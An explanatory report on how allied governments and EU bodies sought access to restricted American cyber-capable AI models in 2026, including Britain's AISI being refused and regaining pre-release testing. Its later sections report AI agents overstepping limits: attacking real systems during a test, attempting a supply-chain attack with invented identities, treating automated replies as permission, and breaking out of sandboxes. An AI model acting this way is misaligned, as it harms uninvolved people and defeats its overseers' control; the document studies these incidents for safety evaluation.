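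The American AI Exports Program is a separate effort to promote exports, and did not grow out of the Evian talks on exempting allies from a security restriction. Under the programme, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. It had received 78 applications by July but was still in its early stages in August, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

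As of December 2026, no formal G7 trusted-partner scheme is publicly known. If ministers did finalise Macron's platform in September, no list of members or rules for joining is publicly known either. The clearest change in allied access that autumn came through talks between two governments. In late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving Britain's AISI new models before release, but it had reversed that request by 12 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

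### The argument in premises

Macron was answering journalists and did not set out a formal argument. His remarks and the reported plan for vetting do fit together into one, however:

1. Frontier models can make attackers stronger.
2. A supplier will share such a model only if misuse and leaks are contained.
3. National agencies can contain misuse and leaks better together than apart.
4. Therefore the agencies must cooperate first.

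The claim about attackers is the easiest to accept. AISI has watched models take over simulated company networks, and Kirton writes that Mythos shocked the G7 leaders by showing how vulnerable their own systems were. The same skills also help defenders, which doesn't contradict the claim but does matter for decisions about access. A hospital in Lyon that cannot use Mythos 5 to find its own flaws is no safer without it, and it may face attackers who have a comparable model. Withholding a model while governments arrange cooperation therefore has security risks too.

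The case for restricting any one model also weakens as others catch up. If the seven governments took a year to negotiate access to Mythos 5, openly released models might have matched it by then. The likely reply is that Anthropic and OpenAI will have released stronger models in the meantime. That reply is fair only if the agencies build a standing arrangement that covers each new model, rather than negotiating again for each one.

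The premise about suppliers fits what Lutnick did in June. He stopped access because he feared misuse, and restored it when Anthropic's safeguards and promises satisfied him. "Contained" has to mean that the supplier considers the remaining risk low enough, since Anthropic released Fable 5 while conceding that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak for it eventually. In June the company and its government disagreed about how low was low enough, so an ally trying to meet the standard would have had to guess which of them to satisfy.

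Suppliers also refuse for reasons that have little to do with leaks. The White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI, saying that the developers were American and their systems should be tested in the United States first, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relays reports from the Telegraph and Politico. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The Telegraph attributes the later decision to allow access to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and mentions no new British security measure.

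This does not refute the premise, because "only if" makes containment necessary for sharing but not sufficient. It does weaken the argument as advice to France, which could secure every network and vet every bank and still be refused for reasons of trade or politics. Axios described Europe as a restraint on the United States, an indispensable partner and a competitor, and better security would not end that competition.

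Whether agencies do better together depends on what each one knows. Suppose a criminal steals the login of a French water company that has permission to use Mythos 5. Anthropic can see strange requests from the account, but it may not know whether they come from an intruder or a new project at the company. ANSSI can phone the company and may already be investigating the break-in. An American agency may recognise the same attacker from a case in Ohio. Without an arrangement for sharing this information, they could take weeks to work out what happened.

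The same is true of choosing customers, which matters most for models with relaxed safeguards. A national agency is better placed than a company in San Francisco to find out who owns a small French engineering firm, which bears directly on Lutnick's fear of diversion. Kirton also argued, on the eve of the executives' lunch, that they could tell Trump that America's own cybersecurity depended on "critical inputs" from trusted G7 friends. He does not say which inputs, but reports of flaws in software that both countries use would be an obvious example.

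Involving more agencies may not always improve safety, for two reasons. Every office that receives details of a jailbreak or an unrepaired flaw is another place from which a spy can steal them. And an agency that vets its own country's companies is under pressure to approve them, because its government wants them to have the best tools. A supplier can deal with much of this by sharing only what a partner needs and keeping the final decision on access for itself. If it hosts the model, it can also close an account that the foreign agency should never have approved. These precautions make cooperation safer, but they leave the supplier in charge, which is what Macron complained about.

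Macron's conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises, even if all of them are true. Agencies may contain misuse better together, but a developer may still contain it well enough without them. The conclusion would follow only if safeguards, customer checks and monitoring by the developer always fell short without help from foreign agencies. Fable 5 is a counterexample, at least by Commerce's standard, because Lutnick let foreigners use it again after Anthropic had dealt only with the US government.

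### First in time, or a condition?

Macron's "first" may be about timing, meaning that the agencies should work out their cooperation before access is given. Events in 2026 did not follow that order. OpenAI was already in the process of giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to NATO while diplomats were still discussing trusted partners in Evian, according to the Financial Times, as relayed by Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a “trusted partner” scheme*. Users in Paris regained access to Fable 5 two weeks after the summit, and there is no record that this required a new agreement between French and American agencies. ENISA and NATO were known and trusted long before June, so cooperation had arguably come first. But in that case the agencies had already done much of what Macron said they must do, and their earlier cooperation does not explain why Washington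 still kept other models back.

Requiring cooperation strictly before access is also difficult in practice, because an agency that has never used a model will struggle to judge which companies can use it safely or what misuse would look like. The EU wanted access to Mythos in June so that it could study the model's implications. Some access therefore has to come before useful cooperation, or at least alongside it. A sensible sequence might be a few weeks of supervised testing by the agencies, then access for a few companies they have vetted, then access for more companies as the agencies learn.

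Or "first" may mean that governments should share a model only if their agencies also cooperate, whichever starts earlier. Past cases of sharing without cooperation cannot refute this condition, since the supplier may have been careless or lucky. Whether it is justified depends on the risks, which differ with the kind of access. For a hosted model with its safeguards on, such as Fable 5, the condition seems too strict, because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer on its own. The condition is much more plausible for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and most plausible for a copy of the weights on foreign machines, because only the host country's authorities are in a position to protect that copy.

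Macron probably meant "déjà" in its milder sense, "for a start", rather than as a strict condition. He was pressing Washington to open up within weeks, and a firm rule that agencies must finish their work first would have given the Americans a respectable reason to wait. If so, he was proposing contact between agencies as the easiest place to begin with a reluctant government, and all seven leaders did sign a statement encouraging more such contact.

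## How do the European Union and other governments get access?

There was no G7 scheme to apply to, so foreign governments mainly asked the companies for access. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had a specialised OpenAI model by July 2026, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September. Since August, the EU has also had the legal power to demand access. Several governments have also appealed to the US government, with few publicly known results.

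### Project Glasswing outside the United States

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April. AISI was the only one outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). That spring, Politico asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about their dealings with the company. Only Germany's BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, and only for talks, heise online's *Anthropic* reports.

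On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, based in more than 15 countries. They include power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic says a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and it estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A large phone maker meets that test more easily than a small country's interior ministry, though the ministry still benefits when the phone maker repairs its software.

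Anthropic selects the partners, and the announcement describes no application procedure. Each partner must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets the model, but the announcement does not list them. Anthropic says it planned the expansion in close collaboration with the US government and others. Partners use Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws, write repairs, check new software before release and stage attacks on their own systems. By June the first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic can end a partner's access, and the Commerce Department can force it to do so by requiring licences again.

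Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries, but the Financial Times did, citing a person familiar with the matter. According to the Australian business publication Capital Brief, the newspaper's list includes partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. Others are in India, Japan, South Korea and eight other European countries, including France and Germany. The Free Press Journal reports that the newspaper named Samsung, the payment-messaging network Swift, the settlement company Euroclear, NATO and ENISA among the partners.

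A country appears on this list if at least one organisation there joined the programme, which does not mean that its government has access. For example, Samsung uses Mythos Preview on its own code, but this gives South Korea's cybersecurity agency no login and no right to see the results. NATO and ENISA are the only public bodies outside the United States that these reports name among the new partners.

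The list also includes some partners that did not yet have access. The Financial Times reported in early June that ENISA had been granted access, but the agency did not start testing a Mythos model until about three months later. Other partners may have waited too, and it is not publicly known how many of the foreign organisations now use a Mythos model.

### ENISA's three-month wait

In early May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA officials to discuss its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Lucilla Sioli, who directs the European Commission's AI Office, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that her office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained the model.

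EU officials met Anthropic's leaders in San Francisco in late May. The following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, which would make the agency the first EU body with access to a Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Commission confirmed the offer on Monday 1 June.

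The two sides still had to agree on terms. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* reported that one open question was what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. Any hosted model raises this problem. If ENISA asks Mythos to look for flaws in the software that runs an EU institution, the code goes to computers that Anthropic controls, and those computers send back the list of flaws. An American company, subject to American law, could then hold a record of the institution's weak points. ENISA could avoid this by testing the model only on dummy systems, but it would then learn what Mythos can do without fixing any of its own systems.

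The talks over the type and scope of access lasted months, and the June directive complicated them. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved even after Washington eased the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic declined to comment.

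Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and the Commission's spokesman said that ENISA would not get it. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer version is better at cybersecurity and biology and that Anthropic reserves it for verified organisations. An agency that negotiates access to each version separately will often be studying a model that other customers have already replaced.

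None of these accounts mentions a new agreement between ENISA and an American agency. The known obstacles were the scope of access, how much Anthropic could see of EU systems, and US export controls. American and European agencies may have cooperated privately, but there is no public evidence that this secured access to the model.

It is hard to say how much the delay harmed Europe. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the same committee in May that companies were successfully using less sophisticated models to repair their own flaws. He expected a few painful years but no "doomsday". ENISA's figures suggest that slow repairs are at least as serious a problem as lack of access to models. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) describes a survey in which 45% of companies that manage other organisations' IT took more than three months to install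 critical fixes on critical systems. A better tool for finding flaws would only lengthen such a company's backlog. But ENISA was still working out in November how AI should affect its rating of the threat to the EU, and it might have been further along with an earlier start.

### OpenAI's access programme

OpenAI reached the European Union sooner. Its programme for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, sorts users into levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates these levels with a publicly known flaw in a common web-programming tool. GPT-5.5 refuses to give an ordinary user a working exploit. It gives a vetted defender the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but refuses to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, accepts that request too, and in OpenAI's example it builds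 the attack and breaks into a test service.

Individuals and organisations apply to OpenAI, which checks who they are. Approved defenders can use GPT-5.5 to find and rank flaws, take apart malicious software and check fixes. Its safeguards still block work such as stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber is for a smaller group that tests defences by attacking them with the owner's permission. For this group, OpenAI adds stronger identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse.

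The company also requires customers to protect their accounts against theft. Since 1 June, individuals who use its most permissive models have had to turn on Advanced Account Security. Organisations can instead attest that their staff use phishing-resistant logins. The published conditions concern the customer's own accounts and do not depend on its government's security or on any treaty.

On 11 May, while Anthropic was still withholding access, OpenAI offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments. Osborne said that OpenAI had begun contacting member states. OpenAI intended the model for EU bodies and for European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities, Quartz reports. Dozens of companies, including Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA, already had GPT-5.5, according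 to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*.

In May the EU had not yet settled which of its bodies would use the model. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as candidates, The Decoder reported. On 1 July he told reporters that the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber and was still pursuing Mythos, according to Axios, but he did not say which body had that access. By September ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, and BDM reports that the agency had OpenAI's most advanced models before Mythos 5 arrived.

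OpenAI took about seven weeks from offer to confirmed access, and Anthropic took more than three months. OpenAI risked less by sharing its model, because GPT-5.5 was already on sale and the company says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable. Anthropic was deciding whether to share a model it considered too dangerous to sell. OpenAI could also win customers and goodwill in Europe while Anthropic was refusing access.

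AISI tested how well the models attack simulated networks, not how quickly an institution could use them to find and repair flaws in its own software. The results are therefore not enough to support TechRepublic's inference that GPT-5.5 would let European institutions protect themselves as well as Mythos would. GPT-5.5-Cyber was a useful substitute, but ENISA had good reason to keep asking for Mythos.

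Neither Germany's BSI nor France's ANSSI is publicly known to have access to a Mythos model or GPT-5.5-Cyber. Either may have received OpenAI's offer to cybersecurity authorities without a public announcement. ENISA's access does not automatically extend to them, because developers approve access for particular users and uses.

### What the AI Act lets the EU demand

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers over their developers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information about a model. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents do not establish whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The office can appoint independent experts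 to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access over a network or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In her RUSI commentary, Hurel contrasts these powers with the American executive order. The EU's powers rest on a published law, while the American threshold is classified. A developer can read Article 92 to learn roughly what the EU may ask for, and it can challenge a request in court.

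Access under Article 92 serves a different purpose from membership of Project Glasswing. If the AI Office evaluated Mythos 5 under that article, its experts could test whether the safeguards hold and whether Anthropic has assessed the risks properly, but they would have no authority to use the model to search European hospitals' software for flaws. ENISA or a hospital's security team needs the model for that work, and needs the developer's help and goodwill to continue it.

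The two also differ in who can end them. Anthropic can close a defender's account at any time, but it cannot withdraw from a lawful evaluation without risking a fine. The US government could still obstruct an evaluation. If the June directive had been in force in August, Anthropic would have needed a US export licence to comply with an Article 92 request for Mythos 5. The company might be fined for refusing, but the AI Office would still not have access to the model.

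The Commission openly used the powers as a threat before they took effect. Regnier said in May that once enforcement began, the EU would make sure it received Mythos "if needed". ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers took effect on 2 August, so the threat may have helped. The powers to examine models that pose systemic risks are in Article 92 of the Act, while Article 55 sets out the duties of those models' developers. BDM places ENISA's testing under Article 55, which it wrongly describes as letting regulators examine such models. The other reports of ENISA's access mention neither article. Anthropic had also made its offer two months before the powers began, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" when he announced the result. Anthropic most likely gave ENISA access voluntarily, knowing that the Commission might otherwise compel it to open the model to the AI Office.

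### Do developers avoid giving access to a regulator?

Hurel claims that the AI Office may ask for access but that developers are reluctant because it is a regulator. Developers may worry that a regulator that finds a weakness in a model's safeguards could open a case, whereas a defender would report it to them and want it fixed. A company that volunteers more than the law requires could therefore be supplying evidence against itself, and the regulator might come to expect the same access to every later model.

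This explanation fits only some of Anthropic's behaviour. Sioli's office talked to the company without getting the model, and the offer went to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act. But fear of a regulator does not explain why Anthropic had turned down the meeting with ENISA officials in early May, or why it had given nothing to the national cybersecurity agencies that Politico asked. Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from nearly everyone, and an agency that defends networks was a natural first choice for a programme with the same purpose.

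OpenAI's conduct counts against the claim more directly. *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the company planned to offer both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber to the AI Office itself. The offer came almost three months before the office could have compelled anything. GPT-5.5 was already public, so the offer conceded fairly little and doesn't show that OpenAI would volunteer an unreleased model. Still, if OpenAI had feared the AI Office above all, it could have made its offer to ENISA alone.

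The evidence supports a weaker claim than Hurel's. Being a regulator probably makes the AI Office a less attractive partner for a developer's most sensitive models, but commercial rivalry and the US government's wishes seem to have mattered more in 2026. The EU can reduce the problem by separating the two jobs, so that ENISA uses models for defence and the AI Office checks compliance. But the separation won't reassure developers much if ENISA passes what it learns to the AI Office, and if ENISA doesn't, the AI Office may miss dangers that ENISA has already seen.

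### Asking Washington

The Commission also opened talks with the American government. When Regnier spoke on 1 July, an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a future technology dialogue, how often it would meet and how senior the participants would be. Officials expected it to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Regnier said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", which would rule out softening the AI Act's powers in return for anything Washington offered.

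As of December 2026, this dialogue has produced no publicly known agreement on model access. The EU got its access through talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those talks still depended on Washington's permission, so the dialogue could have helped without a published result, for example by making officials less likely to object when Anthropic proposed to serve ENISA. Nothing on record shows that this happened.

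Australia had a stronger claim to access than the EU, because its intelligence agencies already exchange secrets with American ones through the Five Eyes. The June directive still shut out Australian security agencies and Australians working on AI in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a partly machine-compiled article from November. The article says that Washington partly relaxed the restrictions after "a couple of months", but the Commerce Department withdrew the formal controls after 18 days. The longer period may reflect how slowly foreign partners got Mythos 5 back.

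Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argues in the article that withholding Mythos from the Five Eyes was wrong because the United States relies on those relationships. She wants Australia to have priority. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, agrees that Australia should want to be first in line but understands why American companies and officials are careful with such powerful tools. Australia may also have something to trade, because it is one of a handful of countries where Anthropic is considering new data centres for training its models. Organisations in Australia were on the June list of Glasswing partners, but so far no Australian government agency is publicly known to have a Mythos model.

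Japan, which is not in the Five Eyes, got much the same result as Australia. It also had new Glasswing partners in June, and again no government agency is publicly known to be among them. If Australia's closer intelligence ties won it better terms, public information doesn't show it. Anthropic's test of how many people an attack could harm is enough to explain the similarity, because the result depends on the partner's software rather than its government's alliances.

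The United Arab Emirates appealed more directly. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios around the start of July that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should be part of the process. He wanted countries to apply similar standards for controlling the technology and objected to having rules imposed on them. This is close to Macron's idea of cooperation, but Sharaf was asking for a say in the rules as well as access. The UAE is not on the reported list of Glasswing locations, and its government is not publicly known to have been given access to a restricted model since.

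The table shows what access each government or EU body has obtained. The dates are from the latest public confirmation or report, and access may have changed since.

| Government or body | Route | Model | Purpose | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: ENISA | Offer to join Project Glasswing, then talks with Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Testing | Has access, 10 September 2026; no access to Mythos 5.1 |
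| EU: ENISA | Access from OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Testing | Has access, 11 September 2026 |
| EU: Commission | OpenAI's offer of 11 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Following the model's deployment and addressing security concerns | Commission says the EU has access, 1 July 2026 |
| EU: AI Office | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act | General-purpose models under the Act | Checking compliance and investigating systemic risks | Powers enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
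| Germany: BSI | Contact with Anthropic | None publicly known | Learning about Mythos Preview | Talks only, spring 2026 |
| France: ANSSI | None publicly known | None publicly known | Not applicable | No access publicly known, December 2026 |
| Australia | Project Glasswing, for organisations in the country | Mythos Preview | Finding and repairing flaws in partners' own software | Partners reported, June 2026; no government access publicly known |
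| Japan | Project Glasswing, for organisations in the country | Mythos Preview | Finding and repairing flaws in partners' own software | Partners reported, June 2026; no government access publicly known |
| United Arab Emirates | Public appeal to be included | None specified | A say in common standards, and access | Request made around 1 July 2026; no result publicly known |

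## Why was Britain's testing institute refused a US model, and how was access restored?

Britain had more reason than most governments to expect access, because it belongs to the Five Eyes and AISI had been testing American models before their release for more than two years. Yet Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it. Britain had already done most of what Macron recommended. Governments that follow his advice will hope that cooperation between agencies guarantees access, though he never said it would.

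### Voluntary agreements

AISI cannot compel developers to let it test their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements with individual companies. By February 2024, it had begun testing models before their release. In September 2025, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as an ongoing voluntary collaboration. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it agreed with Microsoft to work on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

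AISI tests the model, or an unfinished version of it, before launch and can turn off the developer's cyber classifiers. In return, the developer gets an expert outside opinion. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported AISI's results alongside five evaluations of its own. AISI has hired former employees of OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This probably makes developers more willing to trust its work.

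AISI also has an agreement with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2024 the two institutes committed to testing models jointly, exchanging staff, and sharing research and access to models. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it weaker at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models. The two institutes were therefore still working together weeks before the refusal. But testing Kimi K3 needed no American developer's permission, so it is weak evidence of whether Washington wanted AISI to see American models.

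### The missing model

Mythos 5.1 is the less restricted version of the public model Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1.

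AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not tell AISI why it had withheld Mythos 5.1, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not get the model either, so Anthropic had not singled Britain out.

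The Financial Times broke the story around 9 September. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* relays the newspaper's account of the reaction in London. A British government source said that national security officials feared a new pattern in which AISI would no longer see the most advanced models. Some suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold this one, but had no proof. Anthropic had said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of British ministries, had ordered an urgent review of the risk of losing access before the refusal became public.

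AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a September letter to a parliamentary committee, but pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. This was a fair defence, because Astra was probably the more important model to test. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. But testing Astra could not show AISI how an Anthropic model behaves, and what AISI had seen in July gave it particular reason to examine the successor to Mythos 5.

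### The request from the White House

A Politico report in late September seemed to confirm London's suspicion. According to Mint's summary, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official said the administration wanted to review each model and take steps to secure American systems before partners received it. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

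That description is hard to reconcile with the previous three months, when AISI tested Opus 5 in time for its July launch and Astra before its September launch. The official could still be right if American testers had seen both models first. The policy would then concern only the order of testing, and a model might reach AISI late without the White House refusing access.

It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic's refusal. Kommersant dates the request to late September and says that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 afterwards. This is impossible, because the model had come out on 1 September without going to AISI. Either the White House had made its request privately some weeks before Politico learned of it, or Anthropic had first left AISI out for another reason, such as caution after the June directive. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports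 that Anthropic twice declined to submit a model within a month, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1. No OpenAI model is publicly known to have been withheld.

The reports describe a request, not an order, and Politico reported that the companies did not object. But after the June directive, Anthropic could hardly treat the request as optional.

The case casts doubt on the idea that cybersecurity cooperation leads to access, because the request came from an American cybersecurity office and concerned an institute that already worked with CAISI under a written agreement. A week before Politico's report, Martha Dacombe, in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (2026), called AISI's access "a system of patronage" that depended on American companies and now, officials suspected, on the US government as well.

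### What AISI found in July

A supplier that shuts out a foreign tester also loses information about its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI learned a good deal from AISI's tests in the summer of 2026, although the most important finding came from an evaluation that went wrong.

In July, AISI compared two simulated company networks by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. Each agent (a model working through a task on its own) had to find a protected piece of data. AISI turned off the classifiers and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents in 10 of the runs took on the live internet against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

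| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is less certain than it looks because the 19 actions were not independent. Most were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and some later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

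AISI accepted part of the blame. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify what the agents could use the internet for, as OpenAI noted in its account. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. Its general security alarms picked up unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

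Anthropic and AISI studied the incident together and published their findings on 23 October. Anthropic replayed the transcript many times from one point shortly before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. AISI found that Mythos 5 often carried on even after it repeatedly received information that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Since other models mostly behaved better from the same starting point, AISI's mistakes in setting up the test cannot be the whole explanation. For Anthropic, this is a fault in one particular model that it can try to correct.

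Anthropic's tests suggest that the fault persisted in the model that AISI was refused. The company gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

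### The simulated test of Astra

AISI used the July incident to design a safer test of GPT-6 Astra before its release. It again turned off the classifiers, but this time it simulated the internet so that the model could not reach real systems. AISI counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that others build into their own products) against a target outside the test's scope. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

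To test whether vague wording had caused the attacks, AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It also often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

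These percentages do not predict how often Astra would attack real software. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block such behaviour. A model that notices it is in a simulation may also act differently from one that believes its targets are real, which AISI considers the test's main limitation. AISI says only that the model could "possibly" attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The comparison between models is more useful, because a developer would want to know that its newest model oversteps more often than the previous one, and that it relies on filters and monitoring to prevent harm. AISI published the result on 28 September, days after Politico reported the request to withhold models from it.

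### Securing American systems first

The US government had a reasonable case for testing first. A strong new model may find flaws in software that American agencies and hospitals use, and the government would like to fix them before more people get access to the model. The executive order of 2 June already provided for the government to have first access to covered models. AISI's access is also more sensitive than an ordinary customer's because it works without classifiers, and the July incident showed that AISI could lose track for days of what its agents were doing.

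The official did not cite that incident, and it would have been a poor reason to prefer American testers, because OpenAI and Anthropic had also been careless in their testing. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from one of the company's own evaluations and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during the company's cybersecurity evaluations.

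The need to secure American systems first also does not explain how long AISI waited. American organisations had Mythos 5.1 from 1 September, and each was another place from which an account or a finding could leak. AISI would have added one more, run by a close ally and studying simulated networks rather than American ones. A few weeks' delay before launch would fit the stated reason. It is harder to see what the United States gained by making AISI wait weeks longer than American companies, unless it was still repairing its own systems.

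British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider "protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Protectionism usually means shielding a country's firms from foreign competitors, so the term fits British companies better than AISI, which sells nothing that competes with Anthropic. From 1 September, an American software firm admitted to the programme could use Mythos 5.1 to repair its products, while a British rival could not. Minval Politika reports that officials in London worried about this kind of economic damage as well as national security.

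The refusal looks more like a preference for American institutions than a plan to hold Britain back, since AISI got Astra early and ENISA received Mythos 5 in the same month. Either way, an ally loses access, and other countries may be affected too because several of them use AISI's work. After AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that many governments were keen to learn from it, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

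### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on Sunday 11 October that the administration had dropped its request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The first official confirmation came the next day, when Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech in London that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release.

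According to the Telegraph, the access covers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Neither government is publicly known to have released a text of the arrangement, so outsiders cannot tell whether American testers still go first, how long before launch AISI receives a model, or whether Washington can make exceptions. Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

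Access later resumed, and AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November. Two outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, also tested it before release. OpenAI says AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The National Cyber Security Centre used the results to warn British organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

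No public record shows that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. This mattered less by November, because Mythos 5.2 had replaced it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the newer model roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. But AISI had gone about ten weeks without Anthropic's strongest cyber model, and the reversal restored access only for AISI's testing, not for British companies.

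The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the restored access, but Narayan pointed to a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together. AISI had also tightened its security by then. It published an account of the changes on 1 October, and Mathur reported that it later ran its hardest network test with the internet off. These measures may have reassured American officials, but no one has said so publicly.

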